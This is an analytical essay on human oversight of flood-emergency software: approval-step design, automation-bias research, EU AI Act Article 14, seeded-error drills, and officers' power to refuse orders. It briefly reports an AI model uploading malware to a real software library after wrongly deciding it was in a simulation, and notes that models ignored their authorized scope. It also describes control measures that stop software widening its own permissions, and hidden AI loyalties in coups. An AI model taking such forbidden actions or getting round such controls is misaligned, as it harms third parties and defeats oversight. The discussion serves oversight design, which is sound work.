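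### Whether pre-authorized force is a human decision

By Horowitz and Scharre's standard for weapons, a commander who fires a missile at a particular ship has decided to attack that ship, even though the missile steers itself for the next ten minutes. Similarly, an official who orders engineers to breach the northern site if the river passes 8.3 meters tonight has made the decision to breach it. She knows which farms will flood, and she can cancel the order before the river passes that level.

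At the other extreme, a rule that police will remove anyone whose house the software predicts will flood leaves the selection to the software. A legislature sets the penalty for burglary, but a court must still decide whether each defendant is guilty, even when the jury has little doubt, because general rules are bound to miss something about particular people.

Pre-authorization counts as a human decision to the extent that the people who sign it know whom it will affect, have recent information and can withdraw it. An order signed an hour ago for ten named households may qualify, but one that a previous mayor signed five years ago for a whole district is only a policy, even if it describes tonight's flood exactly.

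A river gauge reading is a better condition for breaching the levee than the software's own forecast, because anyone can check the gauge and the software doesn't produce the reading. If engineers may breach the levee when the software reports a 90 percent chance of flooding, the software determines when its own recommendation takes effect. The plan at Birds Point relied on the gauge at Cairo and still left the final order to a general. A city could add a second condition that a person has to report, such as a deputy's confirmation that the farmland is empty.

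### When the rule costs too much

The cost of requiring a human decision depends on how often the decision comes too late. In the earlier levee example, an approver who catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects only 1 percent of correct ones saves about $1 million on average, if she always decides in time. Let *q* be the chance that waiting for her makes a needed breach fail. Nine in ten recommendations are correct, and each failure costs $160 million more than breaching would have, so the delay costs an average of $144 million × *q*. Once *q* exceeds about 0.7 percent, her review costs more than it saves.

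Those figures include only property. If the council would pay another $5 million to give the farmers a decision by someone who has to answer to them, it can tolerate a *q* of about 4 percent, or one failure in 24. Council members may dislike putting a price on this, but a city that keeps the rule however long the delay is in effect willing to pay the value of everything in the flood's path. Preparation matters because a second official on call and excavators already at the levee both reduce *q* without giving up the human decision.

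The city needs a separate rule for saving lives. Suppose an officer finds a child alone in a house that will flood in ten minutes, and the approver doesn't answer the radio. The officer should carry the child out. American courts already allow police to enter a home without a warrant to help someone in imminent danger, and the city's ordinance can similarly authorize removing the child. The city loses the approver's check, but a person, not the software, still makes the decision and carries it out.

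The levee case is harder because the engineers might have to flood people's land without the required official's authorization. They should breach the levee if many people will probably die otherwise, nobody with authority can be reached, and engineers on the spot have confirmed that the danger is real and the farmland is empty. The ordinance should state this in advance and specify which engineer decides, since otherwise the decision is left to whoever is willing to risk prosecution.

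The city should investigate every use of such an exception and publish the reason that time ran out. Sometimes the water will have come too fast. At Birds Point, however, much of the time was used up in the days before the crews began loading. A city that finds the same thing should set earlier deadlines before it considers letting the software do more.

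## Designing and testing the approval step

A city that has set aside four hours to review 400 households still has to decide what its approvers see, when they see it, and what happens when they press "approve". Researchers have tried several ways to get people to check a machine's advice. Some reduced errors in experiments, but most take time that approvers need for the next household.

### Letting the software propose but not execute

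The city can let the software draft a removal order but give it no means of issuing one, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the approver's attention. Some AI models in 2026 did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorized, so the city must enforce this limit through permissions rather than instructions to the model. A model may misread or disregard an instruction such as "never dispatch officers", but permissions are set on another computer, which rejects the command whatever led the model to send it.

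The software would put its proposals in a queue, and only an approver could release them. She would sign each order with a card or key that the software cannot access. Her signature would cover the exact text, including the address and the time the order expires, so any later change would invalidate the signature. The software's account should not be able to create new approvers, widen its own permissions or edit the record of who signed what.

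The city also has to close indirect routes around the approval step. The software directs bus drivers and sends advice to residents, so it could also send a police team a message to "clear" a street without labeling the message an order. Officers should act only on signed orders that reach them through a channel the software can't write to. Digging equipment and detonators at the levee should not be connected to the software's network. If the network fails, the approver can read an order over the radio with a code that officers check on paper.

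If signing takes 10 seconds, 400 signatures take 67 minutes, or about 13 minutes for each of five approvers. Even with a separate signature for each household, permissions guarantee only that a person acted, and that person may still sign everything in the queue.

### Asking for a judgment before showing the advice

People may think harder about a machine's answer if they have to work on the question themselves first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates.

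Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. When the AI had the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent with the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent among people who answered the same questions without AI. The three designs did not differ clearly from one another.

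The forcing designs left overall accuracy about the same. People using them chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who saw the advice immediately. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did a little worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the published averages puts their accuracy when the AI was right at about 67 percent, compared with 72 percent for the other group, though the difference may be due to chance. The same changes in accuracy on the removal list would spare about 3 families a needless removal but strike 19 endangered households off the list.

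When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a city shouldn't choose its approval screen by asking approvers which one they prefer. These designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so they may not help an exhausted official during an emergency.

A 30-second wait for each of 400 households adds 3 hours and 20 minutes of work, or 40 minutes each for five reviewers. Having reviewers answer first may take less time, since it added 14 seconds per case in the puzzle experiment with timers.

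An approver can't easily judge a removal list before learning what the software recommends, because the list contains only addresses it recommended. The city could mix in 100 addresses that fell just short of the software's cutoff and hide the recommendation until the approver has judged each house from its elevation, the forecast depth and what the city knows about the residents. This would also help her find people the software missed. It would add an hour for each of the five reviewers, so the police would have to start on the first households while the review continued. The levee decision is easier, because the official can spend ten minutes writing down what she would do and what would change her mind before reading the recommendation.

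Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss a more elaborate version called a *reflection machine*, software that asks questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it, what else could explain the data and what the system may have overlooked. Before a breach, it might ask the official who could be on the farmland and when anyone last checked. Jovchevski and colleagues present this as a proposal and do not test it. They limit it to work without severe time pressure and concede that mandatory questions can become routine. To counter this, they suggest that the machine ask unpredictable follow-up questions based on the person's last answer.

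They also argue that people are less likely to defer to a reflection machine than to other software, because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly reassuring, since a question about the farmland may distract the official from the height of the levee. At two minutes per household, the questions would also add more than 13 hours to the review of the removal list, so they make more sense for the breach.

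### Independent evidence and a second approver

The approver needs evidence from outside the software's own data, no matter how long she thinks. She can get it with a two-minute call, for example to the public works engineer about the levee or to a neighbor about a house she is unsure of.

The screen can draw attention to such evidence with what Jovchevski and colleagues call *defeaters*, a term from philosophy for information that undermines a reason for believing something. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis of a recommendation, for example by noting that the levee height comes from a 2019 survey. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, as when a gauge upstream shows that the river is already falling. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. But if the approver and the software rely on the same outdated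 source, there may be no contrary evidence to display, and a note about the age of the data may be her only clue.

Too many warnings would make reviewers miss the ones that matter. If 40 of the 400 households have a warning and each takes five minutes to resolve by telephone, the checks add 40 minutes of work for each of five reviewers. If all 400 have one, the checks add nearly seven hours for each reviewer, and the reviewers will soon start ignoring the warnings.

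Showing people contrary evidence may not be enough, because they can disregard it. In a 1992 flight simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, three-quarters of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. A city could therefore require the official to enter the reading from the bridge camera herself before she can approve a breach.

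A second approver seems an obvious further check, but what she adds depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each of them catches 60 percent of the 20 wrong entries and rejects 1 percent of the 380 correct ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Needless removals | Endangered households struck off | Extra visits by an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 8 | About 4 | None |
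| Police remove a household only if both approve | About 3 | About 8 | None |
| Police remove a household if either approves | About 13 | Almost none | None |
| An officer checks the house if they disagree | About 3 | Almost none | About 17 |

Sending an officer is clearly the best of these rules, assuming the officer judges correctly. But it is optimistic to assume that two approvers judge independently. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. It also discusses people's tendency to feel less responsible for a shared task. The two approvers should at least decide before they see each other's answers, and use different sources where they can.

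Two full reviews take 40 hours of work, so finishing within 4 hours requires ten approvers. A city with fewer could assign each household to one approver and reserve second reviews for the levee and for households where removal itself is dangerous, such as one with a patient on a ventilator.

### Warnings, raw data and training

Telling approvers how often the software is wrong takes almost no time, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title.

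One group was warned that such systems make errors and told to check all relevant information. In the first task, its members opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for people who got no warning. In the second, they spent about twice as long reading applicants' interviews with a chatbot. They didn't choose more of the right applicants, but all the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, which is worrying for a city that relies on its approvers' confidence.

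Another group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. They didn't check more or choose better. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which people who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission. The results may differ because of how real the accountability was, or because, as Kupfer and colleagues suggest, people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them anyway. A "You are responsible" notice on the approval screen probably achieves little. The city would do better to have someone review the approver's decisions with her after every flood.

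A general warning also gives her no way to tell which entries are wrong. She would be helped more by learning that the model has overestimated the water on hillside streets in 12 of the last 40 cases. A confidence score may not be enough either. In *To Trust or to Think*, some participants saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was uncertain, and they did not clearly do better than those who saw only an explanation.

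Raw data, such as photographs and gauge readings, let the approver find mistakes that a summary hides. In *Check the box!*, participants could find the planted errors only by opening the detailed pages, and those who opened more of them tended to choose better applicants. Opening the pages may not have caused the better choices, since careful people may both open more pages and choose better. Participants whose summary page showed a single score for each applicant did as well as those who saw three separate ratings, probably because everyone could open the details. If looking at a photograph and an elevation map takes a minute, doing so for every household adds 6 hours and 40 minutes, or 80 minutes for each of five reviewers. The city could instead require it only for households near the cutoff.

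Romeo and Conti think that getting people to engage with the evidence is more promising than giving them explanations. They warn that even a simple explanation can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

Training happens before the flood, so it doesn't take up time during it. In the crew experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify. In other experiments they cite, people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less later. This suggests letting approvers make mistakes in a drill instead of only lecturing them about bias. But the drill should also include many surprising recommendations that are correct, so that it doesn't cause algorithm aversion.

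The city can't assume that experience will have the same effect. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a study in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not reported.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties by requiring companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand a system's capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

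These duties will apply to the emergency call and dispatch software on the Act's high-risk list. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, EENA, the European association for the 112 emergency number, expects call centers and other services to review some of their practices.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the fields in which a false match is most likely to lead to somebody's detention. The rule would not cover a list of flooded houses, so a city that wants two people to approve a removal has to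 write that into its own ordinance.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. A vendor might satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that because the Act's article on oversight demands *effective* oversight, courts should read it as requiring measures that reduce the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also think the law puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the city decides how many cases each approver gets, how long her shift lasts and what training she has. A separate provision of the Act requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read this provision as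 requiring the organization to address the causes of the bias that it controls.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier worry that this will encourage vendors to make people too suspicious of AI recommendations. For example, a vendor could attach a warning to every recommendation to reduce blind approval, and the approver might then strike endangered households off the list. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on all the relevant biases.

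Enforcement would be difficult because one bad approval rarely proves bias. The approver may have weighed the evidence and been wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check records and time stamps for signs of inattention. They suggest that the best method would be to test every oversight arrangement for the bias, but doubt that legislators will require this because of the expense. They also point out that a company can comply with Article 14 and still be making an automated decision under data protection law, if the person's approval merely follows the software's output.

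### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. In his view, rules that rely on such protection give officials a false sense of security about adopting the algorithm and make the vendors and policymakers behind it less accountable.

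Suppose a council would refuse to buy software that wrongly lists 20 households for removal, but agrees when the vendor promises that an official will have to approve each entry. If the official catches 10 percent of the errors, police still remove 18 households needlessly, and the vendor can blame her.

Green proposes that an agency show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports its proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have to approve this justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

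One reply is that imperfect oversight may still be worthwhile. In *To Trust or to Think*, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often with the forcing designs, and experts doing familiar work may resist it better than online volunteers. This partly answers Green's claim about what people can do. His worry about why the council bought the software remains, because a reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors can give the council as much false comfort as one who catches none.

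Laux and Ruschemeier, who cite Green, offer a different solution. If the law requires oversight to be effective, an agency can't excuse a bad tool merely by assigning a person to oversee it. This would answer much of Green's objection if someone tests the oversight and has the power to withdraw the tool.

A defender of the proposal can also say that the approver does more than catch errors. She can refuse to order a removal or explain one to the family, and a city that abolished her role might keep the software anyway. Green's argument means that the city shouldn't cite her presence as evidence that the list is accurate, but it gives no reason to let software order removals on its own. When the council decides whether to buy the software, it should assume that she will catch none of the errors, and relax that assumption only as far as drill results justify.

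### Testing the step with seeded errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can establish that the approver holds the right office and that her screen has a "reject" button. To find out whether she uses the button correctly, the city has to give her wrong recommendations and see whether she rejects them.

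Someone who works for neither the vendor nor the emergency office should prepare the seeded errors, preferably from mistakes in past floods. The errors might include an old levee height, a family that has already left, or a street the software added after the approver signed. Some should be omissions, such as a ground-floor flat missing from the list. The drill should run by day and at night, with the usual number of staff and the real deadline, and at least once with the network down.

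Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in working systems too, and pointing them out when users miss them. That might keep people alert in a personnel office. During a flood, a planted error that nobody caught could send police to a family's house, so the city should plant errors only in drills whose orders cannot reach anyone.

Suppose the approvers face 60 seeded errors and catch them all. If they really missed 5 percent of such errors, the chance of catching 60 in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. So the result supports a miss rate below about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In general, after *n* seeded errors and no misses, the upper limit *m* is the value for which (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. A few misses raise the limit quickly:

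| Seeded errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The calculation holds only if the seeded errors resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. It also treats each error as a separate trial, but sixty houses listed because of one outdated survey are closer to a single trial. The city must also set the number of errors beforehand, because the figure is meaningless if the city keeps running drills until one goes well.

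The errors in the test should be about as rare as in a real flood, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 1,200 recommendations. At 3 minutes each, that is 60 hours of work, or three four-hour drills for each of five approvers. The result describes the five as a team, so one of them may be much weaker than the rest without it showing.

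The other 1,140 recommendations are correct, and they test how often the team makes the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct recommendation. If leaving an endangered household in place is ten times as bad as removing a safe one, a team that catches nearly all the wrong recommendations can reject about 0.5 percent of the correct ones before its review does more harm than good. If the team wrongly rejects one of the 1,140, the upper limit on its rate of wrongful rejection is about 0.4 percent, which is just low enough. If it rejects two, the limit is nearly 0.6 percent, which is too high. The city can tolerate more wrongful rejections if a rejection only sends an officer to look at the house.

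During a real flood, nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, so the override rate alone is hard to interpret. In drills, the city can separately count the wrong recommendations that were approved and the correct ones that were rejected. After a flood, staff can compare approvals and rejections with where the water reached, and check whether either kind of mistake is concentrated in one neighborhood.

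Time per decision can reveal approvals made too quickly for anyone to have thought about them. If opening the photograph and reading the entry takes at least 20 seconds, someone who approved after 4 seconds can't have done both. The city should look at the spread of times as well as the average, and compare the start of a shift with the end. A long time doesn't prove that the approver considered the decision, since they may have been answering the telephone.

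All of this requires a log of what the approver saw. It should preserve the screen as it appeared, including the options, their order, the default and the age of the data. It should also record her first judgment, the evidence she opened, her final decision and when she made it. The city, not the vendor, should keep the log, and the software should be unable to change it. If a removal goes wrong, the log can show whether she ignored a warning or never received one.

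### Results that should suspend the arrangement

The council should set its limits before the first drill, because officials who have already paid for the software will be tempted to call a bad result acceptable. It should run the drills well before the flood season, so that there is time to repair any failure. During a suspension, the software can go on forecasting, routing buses and drafting advice. Officials would decide on removals and breaches using their own registers, gauge readings and engineers' estimates, so they need to have all three ready.

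Any of the following should trigger a suspension:

- An order reaches officers or engineers without a valid signature, or the software alters a signed order, its own permissions or the log. One occurrence is enough.
- The upper limit on the miss rate, not just the rate observed in the drill, exceeds what the council allowed.
- Approvers reject so many correct recommendations that their review does more harm than good, even after officers check the doubtful houses.
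- Approvers miss every seeded error that comes from a particular source, such as the levee survey, and the city has no independent way to check it.
- Approvers regularly decide faster than anyone could read the evidence, or can't say afterwards why the software recommended the act.
- Either kind of mistake falls much more heavily on one neighborhood or group of residents.
- The approvers can't finish within the time budget with the staff who would really be on duty.
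- The log of a real decision doesn't show what the approver saw.
- The vendor changes the model, or the city changes the data, the screen or the cutoff, and nobody has repeated the tests.

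## Keeping enforcers able to refuse

An approval step protects families better from a mistaken official than from a dishonest one. Suppose a mayor uses her flood powers to clear a neighborhood that votes against her. She holds the right office, reads every entry and signs each order, so nobody who checks the log finds anything wrong. The police officers she sends to remove the residents may be the last people who can stop her.

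### Why rulers need cooperation

Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, clerks to process the arrests and lawyers to draft the decrees. He can replace any one of them, but he fails if enough of them refuse.

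AI may remove this check by doing the work of people who could have refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Leaders could fill an army or a civil service with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that everyone else believes are neutral, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to forbid AI help with coups, audit systems for hidden loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several bodies. Their warning is untested, since no coup of this kind has happened yet.

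The proposal for emergencies closes the most direct route, because software never uses force. But a ruler also needs people who don't use force themselves, such as planners and clerks, and they can refuse too. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry that helped turn Congress against Nixon. Under the proposal, software may take over much of the work of planners and clerks, which would leave them fewer chances to refuse.

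Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to supply some of that resistance. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 to set out how Claude should behave, observes that people seizing power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks.

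### Leipzig, October 9, 1989

East Germany's government expected a large demonstration in Leipzig that Monday and prepared to crush it. Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* puts the assembled force at about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and factory militiamen, while the BBC's *East Germany 1989* counts about 6,000 armed police and plainclothes agents. If these forces couldn't keep a march from forming, they were to split it up, surround the separate groups and arrest the leaders. They had rehearsed this the day before.

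More than 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9, 1989. At 6:35 p.m. the police chief obtained a decision from the interior minister that the police should only protect themselves. According to the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, the police chief instead suggested a retreat, nobody could reach the party leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone, and the acting party secretary in Leipzig revoked the order on his own. By Hertle's account, the secretary also asked Berlin whether to break up the march at the main station, but the marchers had passed it by the time Berlin called back.

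The forces held back because their commanders told them to, and Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the leadership's will. But some enforcers had already refused quietly. Five militia companies turned out at 40 to 58 percent strength. According to an archive note in Stasi-Mediathek's *Einschätzung der Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen bei der Aktion "Jubiläum 40"* (1989), militiamen did not want to fight their own people and were leaving the party in large numbers. Open refusal was riskier. The opposition newsletter telegraph (1989) reported that nobody knew what had happened to riot police in Berlin and Leipzig who had refused to beat demonstrators.

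Security forces facing peaceful crowds commonly stay away. In *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism and the withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent campaigns. They describe the earlier evidence as limited and mixed. An older policy brief by Gates, Dahl and Nygård, *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (2016), reports that a nonviolent campaign is much more likely to succeed if security forces defect, and it counts standing idly by as defection.

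Soldiers also consider who is likely to win. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* compares Egypt, where the army sided with the protesters, with Bahrain, where it stayed loyal, and Syria, where it split. It concludes that even badly treated troops rarely defect if they think the state can survive the uprising.

How a government organizes its forces also affects whether they defect. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defection under rulers who had used many different measures to protect themselves from coups. But research summarized by Peace Science Digest distinguishes forces meant to balance one another from forces that specialize in different tasks. It estimates that, for an average country, the likelihood of defection falls from 76 to 14 percent as specialization rises from minimal to moderate. Specialized forces may be better at suppressing an uprising, which gives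 their members less reason to join it.

An officer in a flood has less protection if he refuses orders than the militiamen of Leipzig had. He faces one family at a time, so there is no crowd to make the operation look hopeless, and his absence from a team of two is easy to notice.

### Evidence of obedience

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, which began in 1961, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was acting and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Milgram then changed the arrangement, and obedience changed a great deal:

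| What Milgram changed | Who continued to 450 volts | A similar situation in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer did another part of the task | 37 of 40 | A clerk prepares addresses for the police |
| The volunteer had to force the man's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 | An officer carries somebody out |
| The experimenter gave his instructions by telephone | About one in five | An order arrives on a tablet |
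| Two other apparent volunteers refused first | 4 of 40 | A police team learns that another team has refused |

Milgram thought people had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and become instruments of the experimenter. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers continued because they believed in the research and wanted to help it. The experimenter's last set phrase for people who hesitated was "You have no other choice, you must go on." In a partial repetition that Jerry Burger published in 2009, everyone who heard that phrase stopped. Gina Perry and colleagues reexamined Milgram's records and reported in 2020 that volunteers who believed the shocks were really hurting the man were more likely to refuse. If these critics are right, people may find it easier to resist a bare command than a good reason.

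Real police have done far worse with less pressure. In July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg, received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów in occupied Poland. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. The others rounded up the town's Jews and shot about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and the old. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped. He emphasized conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, blamed the men's antisemitism. On either account, permission to refuse was not enough to prevent the massacre.

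### How planning software could weaken refusal

A better plan can need fewer people. If better routes and preparation cut each visit from half an hour to 18 minutes, 30 teams could finish the removals as fast as 50 would have. The city could send the other 20 to help people board buses, but a dishonest mayor could pick the 30 teams least likely to object. Nobody has documented a government using AI in this way. There is some evidence that software refuses less often than the people it might replace. In experiments that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in 2025, people told to cheat for profit mostly refused to cheat fully, while several language models usually complied. This evidence is limited because those models are now old and the task was reporting die rolls.

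A planner can also divide the work so finely that nobody sees what it adds up to, and the historical evidence for this is strong. In July 1942 French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in Paris over two days, using about 27,000 index cards that officials had prepared from a census. Officers had instructions not to discuss people's health or answer their objections. The clerks who sorted the cards arrested nobody, and the officers had only the cards for their own streets. Even so, some policemen warned people beforehand, which is one reason the police found fewer than half of those they were looking for. Browning also found that Battalion 101's men were less troubled by rounding people up for others to kill than by shooting them.

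AI might divide work in a way that makes refusal even rarer, though this is conjecture. In the flood, each of the 50 teams would receive eight addresses, the bus drivers would receive their routes, and the shelters would receive a head count. No team would notice if 380 of the 400 households were in the neighborhood that votes against the mayor.

Orders may also arrive with a more persuasive justification than a tired captain would write. Software can already do this kind of writing, since the military has used Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes. Haslam and Reicher's reading of Milgram suggests that such justifications could make people more willing to obey, but nobody seems to have tested this on police officers ordered to use force. Under the proposal, the mayor gives the order and the software supplies only the reasons, so officers may not resist it as they might resist an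 order from a machine. There is some evidence that people obey less when the order comes from a distance or from a machine. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. In a 2013 study of people told to keep renaming files, a tedious and harmless task, 86 percent obeyed a human experimenter to the end, compared with 46 percent for a small robot.

### Protections and where they fail

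The oldest protection is the duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. In October 1956 Israeli border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work after curfew, unaware that commanders had moved its start to 5 p.m. that day. Officers in nearby villages had similar orders but let people pass. An Israeli court later convicted eight of the men, holding that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag, but all eight were free by 1960.

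This rule is meant for atrocities. An order to remove a family from a house that will stay dry is not obviously unlawful, and neither is one of eight orders from a politically slanted list. An officer who refuses in a doubtful case also bears the legal risk. American military law, for example, presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys has to hope a court will agree with him.

Officers could judge their orders better if they knew what the operation was for. Each order should include the legal power behind it, the evidence about that household and its expiry time. Every team should also get a map of all 400 addresses, without names or medical details, beside a map of the expected flooding. Officers could then see whether the removals match the flooding or the election results. Reasons can also make people less careful, so each order should list what would make it unnecessary,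 such as a ground floor above the forecast water level or a relative already on the way.

An officer with doubts needs to be able to call someone, perhaps a lawyer from a neighboring county, who can suspend the removal and does not report to the mayor or the police chief. If officers object at one household in 20 and each call takes five minutes, the calls take 100 minutes, which one person can manage during the 4 hours of removals. If they object at one in four, the calls take more than 8 hours, and the city needs three people to answer them. If nobody answers, the officer should let an adult who understands the danger stay, tell him when the last bus leaves, and report the address.

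Under the UN's nonbinding 1990 principles on the use of force, governments should not punish officers who refuse orders to use force that the principles forbid. Officers have reason to want binding protection. Cariol Horne, a police officer in Buffalo, New York, lost her job in 2008 after she tried to stop a colleague who she said was choking a handcuffed man. A court restored her pension in 2021. A city can require an outside body to approve any discipline connected with a refusal, but it can't easily stop supervisors from giving officers who refuse bad shifts or passing them over for promotion.

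An officer needs less courage to stop enforcing an order that has expired than to refuse one still in force. Once the order lapses, he has no authority to force anyone out, and he can go home without making a moral argument. The weakness is that orders can be renewed. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has continued for more than four decades because successive presidents have renewed it. A city should therefore require the council to vote on each extension, after hearing from officers who objected.

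### What refusal costs in a flood

If officers refuse mistakenly, people may drown. The streets close in 8 hours. If ten of the 50 teams refuse to take part at all, the other 40 need 5 hours instead of 4 to remove the 400 households, which leaves an hour less to review the list. If 25 teams refuse, the removals take all 8 hours, leaving no time for review. Much less is lost if a team can refuse one household and continue to the next, because another team can visit the skipped address.

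Refusal can also come from prejudice. An officer may refuse to use force in a neighborhood because he doesn't care whether the people there survive. The right to refuse should therefore cover only force, and officers should still have to knock on doors, offer rides and carry out anyone who asks for help.

If only one crew can breach the levee, its refusal may decide whether the city floods. A second crew reduces that danger but makes the first crew's refusal easier to bypass. The city should tell the second crew that the first refused, and why. Milgram's results suggest that this would make a second refusal much more likely, which is useful if the breach is wrong but a serious drawback if it is right. The second crew should also hear the official's answer to the objection before deciding.

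### Whether the software should refuse too

If enforcers can refuse orders, perhaps the software should plan whatever lawful authorities ask. Otherwise a vendor gets a say in official decisions, which was the government's complaint in its dispute with Anthropic. A model may also have too little information to judge an order, and could mistake a justified evacuation for a purge. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library.

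The opposing view is that whoever plans illegitimate coercion takes part in it. Few people would excuse the officials who prepared the index cards in Paris just because they arrested no one themselves. It is less clear whether software can take part in this sense. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, points out that people normally reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. But a program that will not produce the list can check the mayor's power without having a conscience, because the mayor then has to find people who will. If the program does produce the list, its makers may share responsibility for what they knowingly built it to do.

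Leaving everything to the enforcers works only if they understand what they are doing and are free to stop. Software can undermine both conditions while obeying every instruction. So it should never choose officers by how likely they are to obey, divide tasks to hide their purpose, or tailor justifications to overcome a particular officer's doubts. A city can write these prohibitions into its contract and test them in drills. The software can follow them without deciding whether the mayor is legitimate.

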